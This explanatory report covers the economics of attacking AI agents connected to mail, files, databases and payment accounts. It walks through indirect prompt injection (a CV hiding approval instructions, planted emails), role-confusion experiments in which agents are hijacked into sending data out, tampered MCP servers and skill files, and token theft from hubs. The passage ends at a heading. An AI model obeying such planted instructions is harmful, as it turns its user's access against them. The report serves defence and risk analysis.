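# Attacker economics of AI agents: how connected tools, credentials and data change what an attack is worth

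## What an AI agent can reach and how attackers take control of it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail account, a browser or a code repository. Someone who tricks an agent can get whatever its tools reach, which may include a company's files, customer records or money, whereas someone who tricks a chatbot gets text. Attacker economics studies what an attack costs, how often it works, what it brings in, and therefore which targets are worth the effort. Businesses keep connecting agents to more of their systems, and each connection changes that calculation. In May, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, and five other agencies issued guidance on agents, naming autonomy and interconnectedness as the sources of new risk.

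### How an agent acts

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes most deployed language models as passive, meaning that they answer a prompt and do nothing else. In an agent, a program runs the same sort of model in a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool and gives the details, such as a mailbox search for the word "invoice". The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a single request may go through this loop several times and pick up new data on each pass. A good part of what an agent processes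 therefore comes from web pages, attachments and other people's mail rather than from its user or developer.

An integration is a connection that lets an agent read from or act in another system. Developers used to build each one separately, which limited how many there were. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for this custom work. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and despite the name it may run on the user's own laptop. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. Automated builds inflate download counts, so this figure doesn't show how many agents are in use, but it suggests that connecting an agent to tools has become routine.

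### Where the access comes from

To access a connected system, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves it is allowed in. The crudest arrangement is for users to hand over their passwords. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the application then has to store the password and can reach everything the user can reach. The user can't revoke its access without changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it.

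OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, avoids this with a consent step. Suppose a woman wants a printing service to print pictures she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her to a login server that the photo site trusts, where she logs in and approves the request. The printing service never sees her password. It gets an access token, a string of characters that it presents to the photo site with every later request. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf. Its scope defines what its holder can do, such as view photos but not delete them.

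Access tokens normally expire. The login server can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to approve everything again each time. An assistant that sorts the mail every morning for a year depends on a refresh token. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but a thief who also steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. If the server requires the application's own credentials for renewal, the thief needs those too.

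The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents. In principle, a narrow scope keeps each agent to its job, but somebody has to choose the scope before anyone knows exactly what the agent will do. Booth and colleagues put this to industry as an open question, asking how to establish least privilege, meaning only the access that the present task needs, for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict. MCP's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for more when a task needs them. It also describes a fallback for when a server does not specify which scopes it wants, in which the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list and leaves the user to decide on the consent screen.

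Plenty of access involves no consent screen at all. A service account is an account that belongs to a program and not to a person, and OAuth provides for it with a separate procedure in which the program logs in as itself and receives access that someone arranged beforehand. Cruder still is the fixed key in a configuration file. Ngiam (2026), in *How MCP's enterprise authorization extension changes AI agent access control*, writing for the vendor MintMCP, calls this the way most agents reach company applications. Such a key carries all the permissions of whoever created it, gives no sign of which agent used it, and stays valid until someone hunts down every place they pasted it. The habit is not confined to offices. Clawdbot, an open-source personal agent, gained over 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in one week in early 2026, and Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI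 Agents* mentions credentials in plain text and excessive permissions among the gaps that researchers found in it. (Unit 42 is the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.)

Larger companies are moving the other way, towards single sign-on (SSO), in which one login, run by an identity provider such as Okta, opens many applications. The Model Context Protocol project has now extended this to agents. An administrator approves a set of MCP servers, and an employee's agent connects to all of them at first login, within the limits of that employee's groups and roles. Unlike scattered keys, this gives the administrator one place to set policy and one record of who connected to what, but it also makes access to all those servers depend on one login.

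All these arrangements affect the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or spend after one compromise. The blast radius grows as an agent gains connections. Suppose an AI office assistant that manages calendars and drafts documents for staff starts with a mailbox and gains four more connections over the following year.

| Connection | What the assistant can read | What it can do, given full scope |
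|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Correspondence, attachments, password-reset messages | Send mail in the user's name |
| File store | Contracts, plans, spreadsheets | Share, overwrite or delete files |
| Customer database | Names, contact details, purchase histories | Export or alter records |
| Code repository | Source code, and any keys left in it | Change software that the company runs or sells |
| Payment account | Balances, suppliers' bank details | Send money |

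At least part of the right-hand column is optional. Unit 42 gives the example of an agent that prepares for meetings by reading the user's mail. It needs a tool to read messages but not one to write them. But reading mail exposes the agent to text from attackers, because anyone can email the user.

### Three routes to compromise

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, file or message, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish this from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve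 it. Any incoming email could carry such instructions to the office assistant. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that such an attack may work without any direct input from the user.

The assistant uses its own valid token to request something within the token's scope, so the attacker steals no credential and the file store cannot detect that the request originated with a stranger. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, describes the same pattern at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the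 same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its owner and whoever was running it, and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it used its owner's. He proposed tying permission to the request itself. The user would pass the compiler a capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, and nobody can pass on a right they do not have. The office assistant has a worse version of the compiler's problem, because it holds its user's authority over five systems and takes in text from people who have authority over none of them. David C thinks this fault can be cured in classical software but not in a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable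 deputy". He recommends estimating the potential damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had the tools directly.

An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials without involving the model, so better models do nothing to prevent this kind of attack. Tokens sit in the agent's own storage, and copies can end up in a server's cache or logs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol warn that somebody who obtains a token can make requests that look legitimate to the system receiving them. The attacker may not even need to break into the user's company. If the office assistant is a hosted product, its vendor may hold tokens for every customer, and one break-in there could then give access to many customers' mailboxes. A token's scope matters as much here as in the first case. A token that covers only calendar entries is worth little to a thief, but a broad one gives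 direct access to the most sensitive tools without any further prompt for approval.

The remaining route is tampering with what the agent loads. Many useful MCP servers are open-source projects maintained by outsiders, and Unit 42 describes attackers altering one after users have connected to it, so that it quietly copies data elsewhere. Users who follow the usual security advice to install updates promptly then install the malicious version. A local MCP server runs with the same privileges as the agent software that starts it, so a malicious one can do harm without manipulating the model. Model files can hide code that runs when a developer loads them, and the model usually works normally afterwards, so nobody notices. Skill files, which are written instructions that teach an agent a procedure, can carry an attack without hidden code because the agent loads them in order to follow them.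 Using servers run by an established company lowers the risk of a tampered server but does not reduce the danger of planted instructions.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine can never treat the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has no place to make this separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all become one sequence, which the same layers of the model process.

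Developers mark which text in a model's input comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity follows these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recover which label was present. Then they ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Changing the labels barely changed the results for passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, which scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the labels said that the user had written everything. The same measure also predicted hijacking. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate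 rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion between roles to 70% where it found the most.

That is a finding about particular models, and better training might improve on it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training alone can never provide a guarantee. Part of their proof concerns the best possible detector, one that looks at a piece of the model's internal state and judges whether it came from a trusted source. With trusted and untrusted text equally common, its error rate is

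½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same internal states and 0 if they produce them equally often. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector is wrong one time in twenty. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

How much the theorem shows depends on whether the overlap is real. It clearly is at the model's first step, where a word like "send" gets the same numerical code whoever wrote it. For later steps, where context has changed those codes, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that this assumption is reasonable. Even so, the theorem rules out only a guarantee of perfect protection. It does not establish how often attacks succeed, which could in principle be very rarely.

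Pant and colleagues also list three ways around the problem: separate processing for trusted and untrusted text, attention rules that make it impossible for one to influence the other, or an outside program that decides which tool calls go through. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) attempts an architectural fix by adapting existing models to track where each piece of text came from. The outside program is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent because it does not require a new model.

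### What an attacker has to weigh

A planted instruction may fail because the model ignores it, or because the model follows it but lacks the necessary tool. Whether an attack is worth trying therefore depends on four quantities. The number of targets is how many agents will read the poisoned message or how many customers' tokens a vendor stores. The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the data or the money. The value per success depends on the blast radius and on what the attacker can turn into cash. The cost includes finding targets, preparing the attack and getting the proceeds out safely. Economic models combine the four into an expected profit. Giving the office assistant a payment account raises the value of a success but not the cost of writing the email that hijacks it.

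## Economic models of attackers, and what each added connection is worth

The four quantities fit into one line of arithmetic. An attacker who makes N attempts can expect

profit = N·p·V − F − N·c,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, V is what one success brings in, F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack and c is the extra cost of each attempt. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even success rate, the share of attempts that must succeed for the attack to pay for itself:

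p* = (F + N·c) / (N·V).

An attack that succeeds less often than p* loses money. Defenders can therefore discourage it by keeping its success rate below p*, without having to make it impossible.

Security engineers have traditionally pictured one attacker and one defender. The attacker tries every method until something works, so the defender has to block them all. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that this picture cannot describe the whole internet. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most users would never face a determined attacker. Someone who attacks for money has to choose targets, get in, and turn the access into cash. The average gain over all attempts, including failures, has to exceed the cost of all three steps. Herley and several colleagues in the field have other models, each of which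 covers one part of this calculation in detail.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost. An attacker whose infrastructure is in place pays almost nothing extra to send ten million phishing emails instead of five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attack requires some individual effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

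The difference in reach is enormous. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes that it only broke even. A targeted attacker who spends one hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same money. To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker needs

p(targeted) / p(mass) ≥ [N(mass) / N(targeted)] × [V(mass) / V(targeted)].

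If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, but a targeted attacker makes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attack has to succeed ten times as often to earn as much. Greater persuasiveness alone is rarely enough to make up the difference. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones. That 4.5-fold improvement does little to offset a 100,000-fold disadvantage in reach.

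That leaves high-value victims. Herley's targeted attacker needs value to be concentrated in a few people and visible from outside, because an attacker who can't tell who is rich has to pick at random. Wealth is concentrated, since only 1.8% of people in the US have more than the average. Mass attackers make things worse for the targeted attacker by flooding the market with whatever they steal, which lowers its price.

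A planted instruction that goes unchanged to thousands of AI agents is a scalable attack. But agents also make the distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks less clear. Herley counts an attack as non-scalable if it needs effort for each target, and searching a stranger's mailbox for something worth stealing used to take a lot of effort. A hijacked agent can do the searching, and its owner pays for the computing. A language model can also write a personal message to each victim. Herley calculates that personalising messages in the spam campaign would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one. That is too little to pay for human labour and leaves little for computing, but an attacker who expects a larger payoff can spend more.

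### Why most weaknesses go unused

If people are as careless about security as surveys suggest, far more of them should be losing money. Florêncio and Herley (2013) examine this puzzle in a chapter that first appeared in 2011 as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* They cite estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a year, although about 90% in one survey reused passwords. Their explanation is that a mass attacker gets the average result over everybody attacked, and a few easy victims cannot rescue a bad average. In their model the attacker's expected gain is

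(1 − s)·Σ pᵢGᵢ − C,

where pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain if that happens, C is the total cost, and s is the chance that a bank or other service catches the fraud before the attacker collects.

Their best-known example is people who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose such a person has $100 in the bank. The money is easy to take only if the attacker already knows whom to pick. Suppose also that 1% of users have their dog's name as their banking password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of them and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million users attacked. Anyone can run the same search and get into the same accounts, so if 100 attackers try it, each can expect $1 per million users.

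The same reasoning applies to breaking into a low-value account to reach a high-value one. A stolen webmail account leads to a bank account only if the bank uses that address, the thief can find the username, and the bank will send a reset link there, often after the thief answers a security question. Florêncio and Herley estimate the share of mailboxes that are useful in this way at "a percent of a percent of a percent", and the attacker has to pay for all the others too.

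Integrations change this step most. A person who gives an office assistant both a mailbox and a payment account has already linked the two, logged in to each and approved the access. An attacker who takes over the assistant doesn't need to guess which bank goes with which mailbox. The attacker used to need several unlikely steps to succeed, so their small probabilities multiplied. Now the attacker only has to hijack the agent and get past the bank's own fraud checks.

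Florêncio and Herley wrote about consumers and expressly excluded companies. A company is easier to find than a careless individual and usually has more to steal, but it may also employ people who watch for intruders. The model's arithmetic still applies to companies, though the very low success rates in its examples may not.

### Finding the targets worth attacking

An attacker who cannot afford to attack everyone has to guess who will pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a sorting problem. Some fraction d of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them yields a net gain G, and an attack on anyone else wastes its cost C. Attacking everybody makes sense only if

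d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, the attacker's net gain from a success (G) must be at least 99 times the cost of an attempt (C). This is the earlier break-even formula with no fixed cost, because the gross value of a success is G + C.

When that condition fails, attackers have to be selective, and selection works poorly when good targets are rare. Herley imagines an attacker who, shown one viable and one non-viable person, picks the viable one nine times out of ten. A success gains nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, it reaches only 34%, because pursuing the rest would mean attacking too many non-viable people. A tenfold drop in the number of good targets therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold. To get better at spotting good targets, the attacker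 needs examples to learn from, which he lacks.

"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains the choice by the work that follows each reply. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A story about Nigerian millions puts off most readers, which saves the scammer from spending weeks on people who would have backed out later.

Attackers can also run out of money. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a single victim, even if the plan would be profitable in the long run. Herley therefore expects attackers to be more cautious than they would be if they considered only average profit.

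One of Herley's results shows how variety among targets protects people. Suppose an attacker's best plan finds 34% of the viable targets in a population. If those targets are divided into 20 equal groups that each need a different attack, the best plan finds only about 2%, even though no individual target is any better defended. AI agents weaken this protection if thousands of companies run the same few models through the same standard connections, since one planted instruction may then work on many of them. Experiments are needed to measure how well the same instruction carries over from one agent to another.

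### Why attackers keep their old tools

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models the fixed cost F. It starts from the observation that attacks on the web concentrate on about 100 of the some 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. An exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, takes time and skill to write, but reusing it takes little further effort. Its value declines as people install updates. The number of machines still open to it after time t is N·θ·e^(−λt), where θ is the share that had the flaw at the start and λ is the rate of patching.

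Their attacker puts off writing a new exploit as long as

C / (r·N) > [δ / (λ + δ)]·Δθ.

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later, and Δθ is the extra share of machines the new exploit would open. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens almost no extra machines, so Δθ is close to zero and the attacker should leave it alone. Faster patching (a larger λ) makes the right-hand side smaller, so in this model it gives the attacker more reason to wait. If C is zero, the model describes the traditional all-powerful attacker, who might use any flaw at any time.

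Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They built about 2.3 million observations from pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the second attack used the same vulnerability as the first. Repeats of the same vulnerability were the most common pattern in every type of software they examined. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. One exception to the rule of one exploit per version, in Internet Explorer 7, supports the theory because the code for one exploit was nearly a copy of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to write.

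The evidence for the broad pattern is good, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The regression explains only around a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and the results for servers were mixed. Allodi and colleagues note that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern as an unwillingness to work, though they think the busy underground market in exploits makes this unlikely. Their data also date from 2013 or earlier, long before language models could help write exploits, which matters because anything that lowers C shortens the wait before the next attack.

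The paper cites a finding that patching 90% of vulnerable computers may take over six months. A company that hosts an agent can block a known trick for every customer on the same day, which would shorten the trick's useful life considerably. But blocking one wording of an instruction may not block another. If a reworded instruction still works, the attacker pays only a small fraction of F to resume.

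### What five connections are worth

Suppose 100,000 copies of the office assistant work for different companies, and an attacker sends a planted instruction to all of them. The figures here are illustrative. Preparing the attack costs $5,000 and each attempt costs one cent, for a total of $6,000. A hijacked mailbox brings in $20 on average. The file store adds $30, the customer database $50, the code repository $100 and the payment account $200.

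| Connections so far | Value per success (V) | Break-even rate (p*) | Profit if 0.1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | $20 | 0.3% | −$4,000 |
| + File store | $50 | 0.12% | −$1,000 |
| + Customer database | $100 | 0.06% | $4,000 |
| + Code repository | $200 | 0.03% | $14,000 |
| + Payment account | $400 | 0.015% | $34,000 |

A defence that holds the success rate at 0.1% lets through 100 of 100,000 attempts. If each compromised agent is connected only to a mailbox, those 100 successes earn the attacker $2,000, which is less than the attack costs. With all five connections, they earn $40,000. The attack becomes profitable somewhere between the second and third connection, even though the defence is unchanged. To make it unprofitable again with all five connected, the defender would have to cut the success rate almost sevenfold, to below 0.015%.

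Even the mailbox is less safe than it looks in the first row. An attacker who reuses a working instruction from an earlier campaign doesn't pay the $5,000 again. The break-even rate then falls to c/V, which is 0.05% for the mailbox, and the attack that lost $4,000 now makes $1,000. The work-averse attacker reuses attacks for this reason, so a defence can't rely for long on the cost of inventing the first one.

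The 0.1% success rate is an assumption too. Ye and colleagues saw far higher rates in their tests of role confusion, but they sent their attempts straight to the model. In a real campaign, mail filters stop some messages, and some agents never open the ones that get through. The table also keeps p constant as connections increase, though a new connection may bring in more text from strangers and so give the attacker another way to reach the agent.

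### Three ways the value can grow

The table adds up the values of the connections, which is the right approach when each system holds something the attacker can sell separately. The number of connections is therefore a poor guide to the danger. In the example, the payment account is worth as much as the other four connections together, so removing it would halve V. Removing both the mailbox and the file store would reduce V by an eighth.

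Adding up the value of each connection separately misses how connections work together. Stolen data are useless to an outsider until they leave the company, so an attacker needs both a private source and an exit channel, meaning any tool through which a hijacked agent can send data or money out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the software developer Simon Willison warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may control, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over its user's data, but this kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing.

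The number of possible routes is the number of sources multiplied by the number of exits. The assistant's first connection, the mailbox, is one of each because it holds private messages and can send them, so there is 1×1 = 1 route. The file store adds a source and, through its sharing function, an exit, for 2×2 = 4 routes. The customer database adds only a source, for 3×2 = 6. The code repository adds a source and a place to publish, for 4×3 = 12. If the payment account counts as an exit for money, the full assistant, with five connections, has 4×4 = 16 routes.

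That doesn't make the agent sixteen times as valuable, because sending the same contract out by email and through a shared folder earns the attacker nothing extra. The additional exits only raise the chance that at least one works. Suppose a company's filters block half of the attempts at each exit, independently of the others. An attacker with one exit then succeeds 50% of the time, with two 75%, and with four about 94%. If the mailbox, files, customer records and code together hold $200 worth of data, the first exit is worth $100 to the attacker and the fourth adds only $12.50.

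So the growth is very uneven. An agent that reads files, customer records and code but can't send anything out gives an outside thief nothing, although it holds $180 worth of data by the figures above. Adding one unrestricted exit releases the whole $180. An economic model that priced the new tool by its own contents would leave out nearly all of this value. Closing one exit out of four, though, achieves little if the attacker can use the other three.

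Some pairs of connections are worth more together than separately for a different reason. Correspondence with suppliers shows an attacker what a normal payment looks like, which makes a fraudulent one easier to disguise. Willison's trifecta also leaves out some attacks, because it concerns data theft and works best for that purpose. An agent that reads invoices from strangers and can send money is dangerous even without access to private data, and an agent with permission to delete files can do harm even if it has no way to send data out.

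The third pattern is that the value of an attack is multiplied by the number of customers it reaches. A hub is a service that stores access to many customers' systems, so one break-in opens them all. Suppose a skilled intrusion costs $50,000. It would always lose money against a single company whose assistant is worth $400 to the attacker. Against a hub that stores the access tokens of 1,000 such companies, the potential gain is $400,000, so the attack breaks even with a 12.5% chance of success. With 10,000 customers, it breaks even at 1.25%.

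Herley's targeted attacker needs value that is both concentrated and visible. A hub concentrates the value, and a vendor that advertises its customers and integrations makes it visible. The attacker can spend weeks on one target and still reach thousands of companies, including small customers that nobody would bother to attack directly. Those customers' own precautions do little to protect them, although granting narrower scopes limits what the attacker can take.

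### What slows the growth

None of the three patterns continues indefinitely. The simplest limit is overlap between data sources. A contract in the file store may also be an attachment in the mailbox, and many of the people in the customer database also appear in the mail. If half of the file store's value duplicates what is in the mail, connecting it adds $15 instead of $30. Overlap matters less at a hub, because different customers mostly hold different data.

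Somebody then has to turn access into money, which Herley considers much harder than popular accounts suggest. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, and the shortage of mules limits the business more than the shortage of passwords. Stolen bank credentials therefore sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million, and access to a thousand infected machines in rich countries sold for between $100 and $180.

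By those standards, $20 may be generous for a mailbox, although Herley was discussing consumers' accounts and not those of businesses. More interesting is how this labour affects different targets. If each success takes $15 of work to cash in, V falls by $15 and the break-even rate becomes

p* = (F + N·c) / [N·(V − 15)].

For the mailbox alone it rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. For the assistant with five connections it barely changes, from 0.015% to about 0.0156%. Labour therefore protects people with little to steal but gives almost no protection to the well-connected agent. If agents take over some of the work of sorting and using what they find, that protection will weaken for everyone, though moving the money will still be difficult.

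Detection works more evenly because it removes a share of the proceeds. If a bank, a file store or an administrator catches nine out of ten compromises before the attacker collects, the $400 assistant is worth $40 on average. The break-even rate rises to 0.15%, and the attack that made $34,000 at a success rate of 0.1% now loses $2,000. Catching misuse after a hijacking can undo the effect of all the added connections, even if the model is as easy to fool as before. Florêncio and Herley similarly concluded that better fraud detection at banks helps careful and careless customers alike, and may be a better investment than anything that helps customers avoid being tricked.

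Speed matters at a hub because an intruder with 1,000 customers' tokens needs time to go through them, and the first customer to notice something odd may alert the vendor, which can revoke every token at once. If that happens after the intruder has dealt with 40 customers, the attack yields $16,000 instead of $400,000, well under the $50,000 cost of getting in. The attacker's best response is to start with the most valuable customers, so revocation helps the defender less than these averages suggest when a few customers hold most of the value.

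### The attacker's gain and the victim's loss

V measures the attacker's gain, which may be very different from the victim's loss. For money the two are close. Florêncio and Herley note that when an asset is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves less for others, a thief can gain no more than the victim loses. But someone who secretly uses a computer to send spam may make money while its owner barely notices. A vandal who deletes a company's files earns nothing and may do enormous damage. A copied customer list might sell for very little, but the company still has to investigate, inform its customers and perhaps defend itself against them in court.

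Herley describes a journalist whose attackers worked for several hours to get into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. The journalist thought it could have been worse, since the attackers might have gone on to his online banking. Herley disagrees, because anyone who tried to make money from the break-in would probably have been disappointed. The journalist's loss was real, but it had almost nothing to do with how much the attackers could have made.

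Ransom is the main way for criminals to bring their gain closer to the victim's loss. An attacker who locks files that nobody else wants can charge the owner to get them back, at a price that depends on the owner's loss rather than resale value. Good backups reduce both the loss and the ransom an attacker can charge. An agent that can overwrite or delete files makes ransom possible even if it cannot send data out.

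Defenders need to know both the attacker's gain, V, and the victim's loss. V helps to predict whether an attack will come. The loss determines how much it is worth paying to prevent one, and the Gordon–Loeb model and other models of defence spending start from it. A company that uses its loss as an estimate of V will exaggerate how attractive it is to thieves, while one that sets its security budget by V will spend too little on protecting things that only it values.

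The models work least well for attackers who don't want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude people who act from revenge, curiosity or a wish for fame, along with the skilled groups, often working for states, that pursue one chosen target for months. Allodi and colleagues allow an attacker's revenue to consist of admiration on hacker forums, but they too confine their model to mass attacks. The formula can represent a state's interest if V is set very high. If a government would pay $1 million for one company's source code and the intrusion costs $50,000, a 5% chance of success is enough to break even. But nobody outside that government knows the figure, and most of what slows down a thief doesn't apply to a spy, who doesn't need mules or buyers and isn't affected by the falling price of stolen data.

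Detection still helps against a state spy, who learns less if access is lost early, but low profits don't deter one. The traditional model of a single opponent who keeps trying until something works is therefore right for the few organisations that hold something a state badly wants.

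## Past supply-chain attacks and what they earned

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers, so one break-in can give access to many organisations. The best-documented attacks of the past six years made little money relative to the number of organisations they reached.

| Attack | Reached | Exploited, as far as anyone knows | Known proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
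| SolarWinds, 2020 | Under 18,000 customers | 9 US agencies, about 100 companies | Secrets, no known money |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Under 60 IT contractors | Up to 1,500 of their clients | Few ransoms |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Over 1,000 companies | A few that paid | $75–100 million (forecast) |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Test editions of Linux | Nobody | Nothing |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | About 1 in 10 cloud environments | A few crypto payments | Under $50 |
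| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Over 500 packages in the first wave | Unknown | $8.5 million from one later victim |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2,500 organisations | Unknown | Some ransoms, total unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | No confirmed victim | Unknown |

### When every victim takes work

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds in 2019 and spent months practising before they added a backdoor to Orion's updates. Customers began installing it in March 2020, and nobody noticed until December, when the security company FireEye found it while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation.

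SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised update. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders went on to exploit, roughly 0.6% of those customers. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks, then sent its operators the name of the network it was on so they could choose which networks to exploit. They worked by hand inside the ones they chose, in some cases forging sign-on tokens to read cloud email. In Herley's terms, the attack combined scalable delivery with targeted exploitation, so the supply of skilled operators limited the number of victims.

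In July 2021 the ransomware gang REvil exploited unknown flaws in Kaseya's VSA, a program that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 contractors and up to 1,500 of their clients, or about 25 clients per contractor. The encryption took only hours because the gang skipped steps that ransomware crews normally take in each network, such as copying sensitive files and destroying backups. The news site BleepingComputer reported within a week that few victims had paid, since many could restore their own data. REvil also offered a single key to unlock everything for $70 million, or around $47,000 per business. Kaseya obtained a key some three weeks after the attack and said it had paid no ransom. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its 800 or so shops because a supplier of its tills used the software, but the gang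 earned nothing from that loss.

The MOVEit attack is the case where reaching many victims did make money, though most of them paid nothing. The Clop gang found a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and used it in May 2023 to copy data from companies worldwide. Sophos, a security company, describes the attack as the result of long technical preparation. Clop encrypted nothing and only threatened to publish the stolen data.

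In *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, expected Clop's campaign to hit over 1,000 companies directly and perhaps ten times as many indirectly. It saw only a tiny share of victims try to negotiate, and Clop responded by raising its demands. The few victims that paid each gave several times the average ransom of $740,144, and Coveware thought Clop might earn $75–100 million from "just a small handful of victims". If each paid five times the average, 20 to 27 victims would be enough to reach that total, or 2–3% of the companies hit directly.

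That estimate dates from July 2023, while the extortion was still going on, and nobody has published a reliable final total. Sophos mentions industry estimates of the same amount but says they assume that 10% of targets pay, which seems inconsistent with Coveware's estimate that only a handful did. Either way, the average is a poor guide to what any one company paid. Most paid nothing, and Clop had to attack a very large number of companies to be sure of including the few that would pay millions.

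### Years of work for nothing

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with nearly every Linux system. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending its volunteer maintainer useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his machine took half a second too long. The bad version had reached test editions of several Linux systems but not the stable editions that most servers run, and there is no sign that anyone used the backdoor.

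The gamble may still have made sense beforehand. Suppose the work cost $250,000 and the secret key would have been worth $50 million to a government. The attack would then break even at a 0.5% chance of success. But Jia Tan couldn't use the same reputation again, unlike an exploit writer who reuses code. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes other attackers who maintain useful packages for months before turning them malicious, treating legitimacy "as an asset to be spent once".

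### Billions of downloads and less than $50

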